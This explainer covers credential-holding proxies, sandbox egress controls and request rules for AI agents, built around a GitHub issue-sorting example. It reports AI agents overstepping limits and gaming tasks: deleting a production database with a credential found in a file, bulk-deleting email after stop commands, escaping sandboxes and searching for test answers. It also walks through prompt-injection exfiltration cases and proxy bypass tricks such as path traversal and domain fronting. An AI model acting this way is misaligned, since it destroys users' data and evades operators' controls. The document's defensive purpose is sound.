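# Rate limits and anomaly detection for an AI agent's API calls through a credential-holding proxy

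## How an agent reaches an API through a proxy that holds the credentials

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, runs code or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. Much of the work happens on other companies' servers, which the agent reaches through application programming interfaces (APIs), the addresses where a service accepts requests from programs. Most of these services require callers to prove their identity, usually with a credential, which is a secret key or access token sent with each request.

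Several vendors now advise operators to keep the API credential away from the agent. The operator runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, and places a credential-holding proxy outside it. The proxy receives the agent's requests, checks them, adds the credential and forwards them to the service. This makes the credential hard to steal, but the proxy also adds it to any harmful request that passes the checks. The proxy can limit the damage by restricting which requests may pass, capping how many may pass, and detecting traffic that departs from the agent's normal pattern. These controls all depend on what the proxy can read and whether the agent can bypass it.

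### An agent that sorts issues

Suppose a maintainer wants help with one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users report bugs there as numbered issues. The agent lists the open issues, reads each one, asks for missing details in a comment and attaches labels such as "bug". Let the repository be octocat/Hello-World, the specimen in GitHub's own documentation. The job takes four kinds of request, all to the host api.github.com, at addresses that follow the pattern in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues*:

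| Step | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|
| List the issues | GET | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues |
| Read one issue | GET | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347 |
| Post a comment | POST | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347/comments |
| Add a label | POST | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347/labels |

These requests travel in HTTP, the protocol of the web. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, in *RFC 9112*, the standard for version 1.1 of the protocol, set out the layout of a message. A comment on issue 1347 looks like this when it leaves the agent's program:

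```
POST /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 40

{"body":"Which version shows this bug?"}
```

The first line of the request starts with the method, which specifies the type of action. MDN's *A typical HTTP session*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a GET should only retrieve data, while a POST sends data that may change something on the server. The path comes next and identifies what to act on. The headers are on the lines below. The Host header names the server, and GitHub expects the credential in the Authorization header. An empty line separates the headers from the body, which here contains the text of the comment. The server's response has the same layout, except that its first line carries a three-digit status code. When a program asks for a list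 of issues, GitHub may return 200 for success, 404 for a resource it cannot find, or 422 for a request that fails validation.

The credential in this example can do far more than those four things. It is a classic personal access token, GitHub's older type, with the "repo" permission, which grants full access to public and private repositories according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. It covers every repository its owner can open, and it doesn't have to expire. GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower kind with more than 50 separate permissions, each set to no access, read, or read and write, and operators should use this kind when they can. But an agent that posts comments needs write access to issues, which already allows more than reading and sorting, and many other services don't offer permissions this narrow. Broad credentials are also convenient. Docker's *Manage credentials*, a guide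 to the company's sandboxes for agents, shows a one-line command that gives the proxy the credential the developer's GitHub command-line tool already uses.

### Why the credential stays outside the sandbox

The older practice is to put the key where the agent's programs can find it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of the field, reports that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store API keys as unencrypted environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits when it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* notes that code written by an agent can read the files and credentials in its environment. The agent can therefore reveal the key as well as use it, which Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) identify in *CapSeal* as the flaw in the usual design.

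An agent might reveal a key by mistake or through prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the security guide for agents built on its Claude models, gives the example of unusual instructions in a repository's README file. The issue-sorting agent runs this risk all day because its task is to read text written by strangers. An issue could contain an instruction to paste the agent's environment variables into a comment. If the real credential were among them, the comment would expose it publicly, and a thief could then call GitHub from another machine with all of the maintainer's rights. Those calls would bypass the proxy, so its rules and limits would not apply. Keeping the credential outside the sandbox therefore protects the credential itself and is necessary for the other controls to work.

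*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for a fleet of healthcare agents in which an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy's interface but not to the raw credentials. An audit of the fleet had found keys in shell start-up files, world-readable configuration files and workspace folders.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports some experimental evidence that a proxy can keep credentials out of an agent's sandbox. In one test, sandboxed code sent a GET request to GitHub's address for the current user. The code held no credential and supplied no Authorization header, yet GitHub returned status 200 and an authenticated identity. A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common credential locations found no secrets. The test covered only one installation, and a search for known patterns cannot prove that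 no secret was present. The result also shows that code can act on GitHub as an authenticated user without holding a secret.

### One request, from the sandbox to GitHub and back

The comment on issue 1347 takes the following route.

1. A program in the sandbox, perhaps GitHub's command-line tool, builds the request. Many tools refuse to start without a credential, so the operator supplies a meaningless placeholder.
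2. The request reaches the proxy, which identifies the agent and checks the request against its rules.
3. If the host is an authorised host, one that the operator lets this agent reach, the proxy fetches the real credential from its store and writes it into the Authorization header in place of the placeholder.
4. The proxy looks up the network address of api.github.com, opens its own encrypted connection and forwards the request.
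5. GitHub, the upstream API in this case, checks the credential, finds the maintainer's rights attached to it and posts the comment. It returns a status code and a body.
6. The proxy reads the response, may strip out any copy of the credential, and passes the rest to the sandbox.

The designs differ mainly in how an operator sets up the third step. Docker keeps the credential in the keychain of the developer's computer, and its proxy overwrites the header, so the sandbox contains only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed". Docker's built-in GitHub setting covers six hosts, but the issue-sorting agent needs only one of them. In Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the operator writes a short JavaScript function for each host. The function can add the secret to the request, and it can also inspect, change or cancel the request.

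The sixth step is needed because a service may repeat the request's headers in an error message, which would send the credential back to the agent. The proxy can search each response for the secret and mask it, but the search can miss it. *Security*, a documentation page for Permit's proxy, warns that the proxy's filter compares bytes, so it can miss a secret that returns in a different letter case or with unusual character escapes. Compression would also hide the secret from the filter, so Permit's proxy withholds compressed responses entirely.

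### Passthrough and TLS interception

Steps 2, 3 and 6 assume that the proxy can read the request. By default it cannot, because GitHub's API uses HTTPS, which is HTTP encrypted with the TLS protocol. To send HTTPS through a proxy, a program first sends a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a tunnel. Fielding and colleagues specify that the target of a CONNECT request consists of only a host and a port number, with no path. In passthrough mode, the proxy then copies encrypted bytes in both directions. It would record "api.github.com:443" whether the issue-sorting agent was adding a label or deleting a repository.

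Under TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. To do this, it must impersonate GitHub. A client accepts a server only if the server presents a certificate for the right name, signed by an authority the client trusts, so the operator installs the proxy's own certificate authority in the sandbox. When the agent's program connects to api.github.com, the proxy generates a certificate for that name and completes the TLS handshake. It then reads the request, applies its rules, adds the credential and sends the request to GitHub over a second encrypted connection.

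The two modes compare as follows. Most of the entries come from Permit's *Security* page; the line on counting follows from the others.

| | Passthrough | TLS interception |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Readable | Readable |
| Method, path, headers and body | Hidden | Readable |
| Status code and response | Hidden | Readable |
| Adding the credential | Impossible | Possible |
| What the proxy can count | Connections and bytes | Single requests and bytes |
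| Withdrawing the agent's permission | An open tunnel runs on until the client closes it or it falls idle | Takes effect at the next request |

A rule such as "POST only to the comments path" therefore has no effect on an HTTPS tunnel in passthrough mode, which is the Permit proxy's default. Anthropic describes two ways to avoid interception. A program can send its request unencrypted to a nearby proxy address, if it has a setting for that, or the agent can call a purpose-built tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox. For an ordinary program that can only use HTTPS to reach api.github.com, the proxy must intercept the connection to read the method and path. Enforcing such rules takes little extra work, though, because a proxy that adds a credential to an HTTPS request has already decrypted it and can check the path too.

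Interception also strengthens the proxy's check on which host a request is going to. In passthrough mode, the proxy relies on the hostname that the client supplies, and Anthropic cautions that code in the sandbox may exploit this through domain fronting. In domain fronting, the client names a permitted host outside the encryption and a different one inside it.

One drawback is that programming languages look for trusted certificates in different places. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the engineer simedw, lists five environment variables that all have to point to the right file. If one is wrong, some program fails with a TLS error, and an agent may well respond by turning off certificate checks. Programs that accept only one particular certificate may reject the proxy. There is also a security risk, since anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any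 server to the sandboxes that trust that authority. Cloudflare creates a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key affects only one sandbox. In the agent sandboxes on its LangSmith platform, LangChain decrypts HTTPS only for hosts that match a credential setting and passes other traffic through still encrypted.

### Closing every other route

The usual way to point a program at a proxy is to set the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, but programs can ignore them. The `fetch()` function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default, and simedw shows a few lines of Python that connect directly to an outside server.

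The network has to block every destination except the proxy, and the block has to be enforced at a level that code in the sandbox cannot change. Otherwise, the agent could read a private repository through the proxy, with permission, and then send the contents directly to any server, where no proxy rule would apply and no log would record the transfer. Bypassing the proxy to reach GitHub would gain the agent little, because its request would carry a placeholder instead of a real credential.

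In the production set-up that simedw describes, each run of an agent has its own firewall rules, which allow connections only to the proxy's address and port. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older internet protocol, do not cover IPv6, so the set-up disables IPv6. A second set of rules blocks access to other services on the host machine. The sandbox also has no access to DNS, the system that turns hostnames into numerical addresses, because an agent could send data out by encoding it in the hostnames it looks up. The proxy looks up hostnames instead, so it can reject a permitted name that leads to an internal address, such as the one where Amazon's cloud gives a virtual machine its temporary credentials. Anthropic offers a simpler version for containers, which removes the network entirely and leaves one socket, a local channel between processes, that connects to the proxy.

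A product that adds credentials does not necessarily close these exits. According to LangChain's documentation, a LangSmith sandbox can connect to any public hostname on any TCP port unless the operator sets an access list or the organisation's plan imposes one. Data can also leave through the authorised hosts, which stay open in every design.

### Which agent is calling

GitHub identifies the caller by the credential. If ten agents share the maintainer's credential, GitHub receives one stream of requests from the maintainer, and only the proxy can tell the agents apart. The proxy must do this to give each agent its own rules, request count and record of normal behaviour.

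One method, used by simedw, is to put a signed, short-lived JSON Web Token (JWT) in the proxy address that each sandbox receives. Programs in the sandbox send the JWT to the proxy in the Proxy-Authorization header. The proxy verifies the signature and reads from the JWT which customer is running the agent and what this run may do. The agent can read the JWT and could leak it. That would matter much less than leaking a GitHub credential, because the JWT works only at the proxy and soon expires, but another sandbox that obtained it could make requests that appear to come from the first agent.

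The other method gets the caller's identity from the platform. In Cloudflare's design, the function that handles a request also receives the ID of the container that sent it, and can use that ID to choose the credential. This method is more robust where the platform supports it, because the sandbox holds nothing an agent could copy. However, it identifies only the sandbox, so it cannot distinguish between two agents in the same one.

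For the issue-sorting agent, the operator starts a fresh sandbox for each task and uses the platform's ID. That ID also identifies the session, which is all the calls an agent makes for one task. The proxy intercepts TLS for api.github.com and refuses every other host, so it knows each request's session and can read the method, path and body before adding the maintainer's credential.

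## What an agent can still do wrong with authorised access

A proxy that can read every request does not restrict any of them until the operator gives it rules about which to refuse. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a tutorial for agent developers, sets up a proxy that adds a credential to requests for a private wiki. The tutorial warns that any call to an allowed host receives the credential, whatever the path or method.

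With the maintainer's broad credential, the issue-sorting agent could read files in private repositories, delete users' comments, push code, or open an issue in a stranger's public repository. GitHub would accept these requests because the maintainer has those rights.

### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its security failures and fixes, *How we contain Claude across products*, lists three sources of misuse: the user, the model and an outside attacker.

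A user may maliciously or carelessly direct an agent to do harm. Anthropic's examples include asking the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. The maintainer in the GitHub example might ask the agent to "clean up" old issues without expecting it to close several hundred of them.

A model may also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test and escape a sandbox to finish a task. More capable models don't necessarily reduce this risk. They make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

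An outside attacker can work through whatever the agent reads or connects to, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the agent, including the proxy. To attack the issue-sorting agent, an attacker needs only a GitHub account, since anyone with one can normally file an issue in a public repository.

These causes call for different remedies, such as clearer instructions, better training and filters on incoming text, but they can produce identical requests. If the agent deletes a comment, the proxy receives the same DELETE request for that comment's path whether the maintainer asked for it carelessly, the model misjudged the task or a stranger suggested it in an issue. A rule at the proxy therefore works even if nobody knows the cause.

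Anthropic's figures suggest that supervision and training are not enough without such rules. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. The higher figure is more relevant to an agent that reads public issues, because a stranger can keep filing new ones.

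### The confused deputy

Part of this problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save them. That directory also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

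The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Checking for sensitive file names would have meant changing the compiler whenever someone added another such file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

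The issue-sorting agent is in a similar position to the compiler. Text from strangers influences what it does, but it acts with the maintainer's authority. When the agent posts a comment, the request to GitHub doesn't show whether the maintainer's task or a stranger's issue prompted the comment.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies Hardy's term to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not distinguish between instructions and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC author's advice to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection rather than hope for a complete fix. He adds that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

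Web services rarely offer credentials as narrow as Hardy's capabilities. GitHub's newer credentials can restrict an agent to the issues of one repository, but not to a single comment on issue 1347. A proxy can partly make up for this by comparing the target of each request with the agent's task.

### Files that left through an approved host

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access to a folder the user selects. A proxy checks outgoing traffic against an allowlist of hosts. The list included api.anthropic.com because the product can't function without Anthropic's API.

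Anthropic learned from an outside report that an attacker could steal files through api.anthropic.com. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to the Files API, the part of Anthropic's service that stores files. The proxy forwarded the requests because their destination was on the allowlist. The files reached the attacker's account even though the sandbox worked as designed.

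Anthropic does not name the reporter, but the case matches *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration that the security company PromptArmor published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. PromptArmor hid instructions in a Word document as invisible text. When the user asked Cowork to analyse a folder of real-estate files using this document, the agent uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial US social security numbers. The attack never required the user's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but in another test the stronger Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route.

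*Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, had described the same route in Claude's earlier code-execution feature in October 2025, before Cowork existed. Anthropic at first closed the report, then confirmed on 30 October that it should not have done so.

Anthropic's fix for Cowork was a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to the company's API. It forwards only requests that carry the credential issued to that virtual machine for its session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch another address. The servers couldn't check the origin themselves because they can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other client. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with it.

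A credential-holding proxy that overwrites the Authorization header gives similar protection by sending the upload to the operator's own account, provided the API doesn't accept a key elsewhere in the request. But control over the credential does not always determine who receives the data. The issue-sorting agent could use the maintainer's credential to paste a private file into an issue in a public repository that the attacker owns, and the attacker would need no key.

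After this case, Anthropic came to see an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that exposes every function behind the host, rather than as a filter on destinations. By allowing api.anthropic.com, it had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. An operator who allows api.github.com so that an agent can label bugs also allows it to push code, invite collaborators and comment on public repositories, as far as the credential permits.

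### Why intent is hard to judge

The Cowork attack depended on instructions that the user had not seen. In February 2026, Anthropic tested a case in which the user personally entered the harmful instructions. In a controlled security exercise, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, presented as an ordinary request for help. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

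All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often agents fall for phishing in general. It is still useful evidence about defences that rely on intent. Anthropic's model-level defences judge an action largely by what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The harmful intent belonged to the person who wrote the email, who took no part in the session. According to Anthropic, a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

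Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. A network rule can block the outgoing request whatever its purpose, and a file system boundary can keep the agent from accessing the credentials. But the email could just as well have contained a request for source code or customer records, which an agent often has to read for its work.

### Four kinds of misuse

A proxy can inspect an agent's traffic, but it often has no reliable information about what caused a request or the intent behind it. Misuse takes four main forms in that traffic, illustrated below with the issue-sorting agent.

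| Kind of misuse | Example | What makes it hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One irreversible call | The agent makes a private repository public | The first request does the damage |
| Many calls that are harmless one at a time | The agent comments on every open issue, or reads every private repository file by file | Each request could be acceptable on its own |
| An ordinary call with the wrong content or recipient | The agent pastes part of a private file into a comment on issue 1347 | The method, path and number of requests all fit the job |
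| Use of the service to reach other systems | The agent adds a webhook, a setting that makes GitHub send data to an outside address | The later traffic comes from GitHub and never passes through the proxy |

### One irreversible call

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

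The agent searched for a credential that would let it delete the volume and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deleting production data. A single POST request deleted the volume and the backups that Railway kept in it. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

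In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the request was authenticated and that the API carried it out as it would have for an automated deployment script. The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower credential. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a credential by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several narrower types, including one for a single project, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

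Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* points out that an AI system generates such a statement from patterns in its training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of its actions. The statement is therefore weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup to work from, but Railway later recovered all the data. Whether a call can be undone depends partly on the service. Railway's web dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume, while its API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of 1 May, extended the 48-hour period to the API.

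The credential in this case came from a file. If a proxy had held it and added it to requests for Railway's API, the same deletion request would still have succeeded. Even a very strict rate limit would have let one request through. A rule on methods and paths might also have failed to block it, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which reading and deleting normally use the same method and path. The delete command was only in the request body.

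### Many calls that are harmless one at a time

Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", lost much of her email to an AI agent in February 2026. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on her own computer and took instructions by chat message. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, Yue said she had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

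This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text the model can process. By Yue's account, compaction removed her original instruction. The agent then began deleting old messages in bulk. Her screenshot shows commands that repeat until no old messages remain, and four messages from her between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last three telling the agent to stop. It kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

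Yue might have approved many of these deletions individually. The harm came from their number and speed, which left her little time to react. The case also shows that an agent can lose its limits partway through a task if they exist only as instructions to the model. A cap at the proxy would have stayed in force because the proxy doesn't depend on the agent's conversation.

Requests that are each authorised can still do harm in large numbers. An agent that may read one customer record can copy the whole database by making enough requests. One that posts useful comments can flood a project with them, and one that calls a paid service can run up a large bill through many small purchases.

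### An ordinary call with the wrong content or recipient

The Cowork upload was an ordinary API call to the wrong recipient. In the GitHub example, the agent has to post comments to do its job, so the proxy can't refuse every POST to the comments path. A comment that contains part of a private file uses the same method and path as any other comment, and a single comment won't exceed a rate limit. An attacker might cause this through prompt injection, or the agent might include the private text because it seemed helpful to the person who reported the bug.

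A wrong recipient is easier to catch than wrong content. The operator can often list the accounts or repositories that should receive data, and the Cowork fix relies on such a check, with the session's own credential determining which account receives the upload. To catch wrong content, the proxy has to interpret the text. A search for known secrets helps, but encoding can defeat it, and the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them.

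An operator may also find little evidence of misuse afterwards. Anthropic warns that when a malicious document has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. The company therefore favours inspecting content before it reaches the model, although this adds delay and will miss some attacks.

### Reaching other systems through the authorised service

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a sandbox in which OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had limited the sandbox's network access to an internal service for installing software packages, which had its own internet connection for downloading them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service and used its connection to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they then compromised parts of OpenAI's research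 infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely in search of answers to the test.

These agents were unusual because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the evaluation and told them to exploit software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, argues that the guardrails it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe. An agent that sorts bug reports is much less likely to attack the services it uses, unless someone else directs it to.

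The sandbox's structure was common, however. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) notes that hosted sandboxes and the machines that automatically build and test software also run code behind a list of permitted hosts. Operators usually consider what data could leave through each host. GitLab, which sells software-development tools, argues that they should also consider what each host can connect to, because an agent that takes over a service can reach whatever that service can reach.

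Sometimes the agent can misuse its access without exploiting a flaw. GitHub offers webhooks as a normal feature, and the maintainer's broad credential permits the agent to create them. For an internal package service, GitLab advises restricting outgoing connections to the sites the service needs. The maintainer can't restrict GitHub's servers this way, so the proxy has to refuse the request to create the webhook.

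## Rules on methods, paths and request contents

The proxy needs rules about individual requests so that it can refuse a new webhook and still let comments through. Each rule describes one kind of request the agent may send, and the proxy refuses any request that matches none of them.

### How the proxy matches a request

Once TLS interception has made a request readable, the proxy can check it in this order:

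1. It separates the path from the query string, the optional part after a question mark, and puts the path into one standard form. It refuses a path that two servers could reasonably read differently.
2. It compares the host and port with the rules, and checks that the Host header names the server the program connected to.
3. It looks for a rule whose method and path pattern both fit.
4. It checks the query parameters if the rule restricts them.
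5. It parses the body if the rule restricts that, and refuses a body that is malformed or too long to inspect.
6. It forwards the request if everything fits. Otherwise it returns an error, usually with status code 403, "Forbidden".

Small mistakes in these steps leave gaps in enforcement. If a parameter appears twice, as in `tag=a&tag=b`, a proxy that checks only the first value would miss the second. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, a guide to its OpenShell software for running agents in sandboxes, specifies that every value must match.

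Many proxies also accept deny rules, which block a request even when an allow rule matches it. They are useful for making exceptions to a broad permission, but they are a poor substitute for an allowlist because any harmful request they miss goes through. Gaps in an allowlist usually just block requests the agent needs. GitHub, for example, ignores case in repository names. If a proxy matches case exactly, an allow rule for octocat/Hello-World will block a request for octocat/hello-world, and the agent has to retry with the exact spelling. A deny rule for octocat/Hello-World would let the lower-case request through, and GitHub would carry it out.

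### The rules for the issue-sorting agent

The agent needs to make four kinds of request, each with its own rule. All four rules apply to api.github.com on port 443, and {number} stands for digits only.

| Rule | Method | Path | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List issues | GET | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues | Only the parameters for filtering and paging |
| 2. Read an issue | GET | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/{number} | No parameters |
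| 3. Post a comment | POST | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/{number}/comments | The body has one field, the comment's text, of at most 2,000 characters |
| 4. Add a label | POST | /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/{number}/labels | Every label is on a fixed list, such as "bug" and "question" |
| Anything else | Any | Any | Refused |

A repository can run an automated workflow when somebody adds a particular label, so the maintainer should leave any such label off the list. The limit of 2,000 characters is a judgement call. It leaves room for a question to the person who reported the bug, but little room for a pasted file.

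Five requests show what the rules do.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| POST the label "bug" to issue 1347 of Hello-World | Forwarded | Rule 4 fits |
| DELETE /repos/octocat/Hello-World | Refused | No rule permits DELETE |
| POST /repos/octocat/Spoon-Knife/issues/12/comments | Refused | Rule 3 covers only Hello-World |
| PATCH /repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/1347, with a body that closes the issue | Refused | Rule 2 covers this path only for GET |
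| POST a comment on issue 1347 that quotes a private file | Forwarded | Rule 3 fits |

GitHub would also refuse the deletion, because deleting a repository requires a separate permission, "delete_repo", that the example's credential lacks. The maintainer's credential permits commenting on Spoon-Knife and closing the issue, so whether those requests succeed depends on the proxy's rules.

The last request gets through because the quoted text is a valid comment. Rules 1 and 2 reduce this danger without inspecting any text, because they let the agent read only the issues of Hello-World, so it cannot fetch a private file from GitHub. A private file could then come only from the sandbox, and the operator can keep such files out of it.

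### Reading the path as the upstream API reads it

These rules depend on the proxy and GitHub interpreting a request's path the same way. The same path can be written in several ways. Two dots mean "go up one level", so `/public/../secret` leads to `/secret`. Percent-encoding writes a character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so a dot can also appear as `%2e` and a slash as `%2F`. If the proxy checks one interpretation of the path and the upstream API acts on another, an agent can get a forbidden request past the rules.

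Until April 2026, OpenShell's proxy checked each path against its rules exactly as the agent had written it, then forwarded it unchanged. A request for `/public/../secret` therefore satisfied a rule that allowed everything under `/public/`, and the upstream server resolved the dots and returned `/secret`. The proxy now converts each path to a standard form before checking it against the rules, and forwards that same form (johntmyers, 2026, *fix(sandbox): canonicalize HTTP request-targets before L7 policy evaluation*).

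It is easy to forward the wrong form of a request. A colleague who reviewed the first version of the repair found that, for unencrypted requests, the proxy checked the standard form but still sent the original. The tests missed this because they covered only the conversion. johntmyers then added tests that check the characters the proxy actually sends.

The same issue has a longer history in Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, and in Istio, a system that manages many Envoy proxies. Red Hat's *Updating the path normalization configuration* and Istio's *Authorization Policy Normalization* describe the settings an operator can choose:

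| Setting | What the proxy changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NONE | Nothing | `/a/../b` stays as it is |
| BASE | Resolves dots and turns backslashes into forward slashes | `/a/../b` becomes `/b` |
| MERGE_SLASHES | Also merges repeated slashes | `/a//b` becomes `/a/b` |
| DECODE_AND_MERGE_SLASHES | Also decodes encoded slashes | `/some%2fdata/%61%62%63` becomes `/some/data/abc` |

Red Hat warns that the first two settings, including the default, BASE, leave open a known vulnerability from 2021. But the most thorough setting isn't right for every service. Red Hat's *Path normalization configuration examples* advises operators to match how the server behind the proxy handles paths. For example, GitLab's API identifies a project as `group%2Fproject`, where the encoded slash is part of a name, so a proxy that decoded the slash would turn a valid address into a different one.

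An encoded slash is thus ambiguous unless the operator knows how the upstream server treats it, and products handle it differently. OpenShell rejects it unless the operator permits it for a particular service. Traefik, another proxy, lets it through by default, according to Traefik's *request path*. Envoy added a setting in 2021 to forward, reject or redirect such requests, according to Envoy's *1.17.3 (May 11, 2021)*, but left it off by default.

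Even a careful conversion can fail if a later server decodes more than the standard permits. Avlasov (2026), in *Double URL Decoding Mismatch Between Edge and Origin Envoy Enables Routing Bypass*, replies for the Envoy project to a report of such a failure. In the report, a path encoded twice passed the first proxy's checks and became a forbidden path when a second server decoded it again. He points out that the second decoding breaks the standard, so the attack works only against non-compliant software. That software is at fault, but an operator who forwards requests to somebody else's service often can't check how it decodes paths.

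A proxy that rejects nonstandard paths doesn't have to guess which resource they refer to. A proxy from Taler, a payment-system project, refuses any path that is not already in standard form. According to a comment in its code, this prevents it from making a decision about one resource and then fetching another. Browsers standardize paths before sending them, so the refusal affects only hand-built requests. The issue-sorting agent's four paths contain only plain letters, digits, hyphens and single slashes, so its proxy can refuse any path with two dots, a double slash or an encoded slash without blocking requests the job needs.

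### Rules in OpenShell and Codex

OpenShell refuses all outgoing traffic by default. An operator can allow some by writing detailed rules or using one of three presets, which NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* defines by method. "Read-only" allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. HEAD fetches only a response's headers, and OPTIONS checks what a server supports. "Read-write" adds POST, PUT and PATCH but not DELETE, while "full" allows everything.

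NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates the read-only preset with requests to GitHub. A GET request for a random aphorism succeeds, but a POST request to open an issue in octocat/hello-world gets a 403 response. The error message and the log both include the method and path.

The presets are coarse. The read-only preset would let the issue-sorting agent read every private repository the maintainer can open, but block its comments. The read-write preset would allow the comments, but also the PATCH request that makes a private repository public. Leaving DELETE out of the allowed methods gives little protection when an API deletes things through POST requests, as Railway's does.

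For this agent, the operator would write out the rules:

```yaml
network_policies:
  issue_sorter:
    name: issue-sorter
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
        rules:
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues"
              method: GET
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/[0-9]*"
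              method: GET
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/[0-9]*/comments"
              method: POST
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/octocat/Hello-World/issues/[0-9]*/labels"
              method: POST
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

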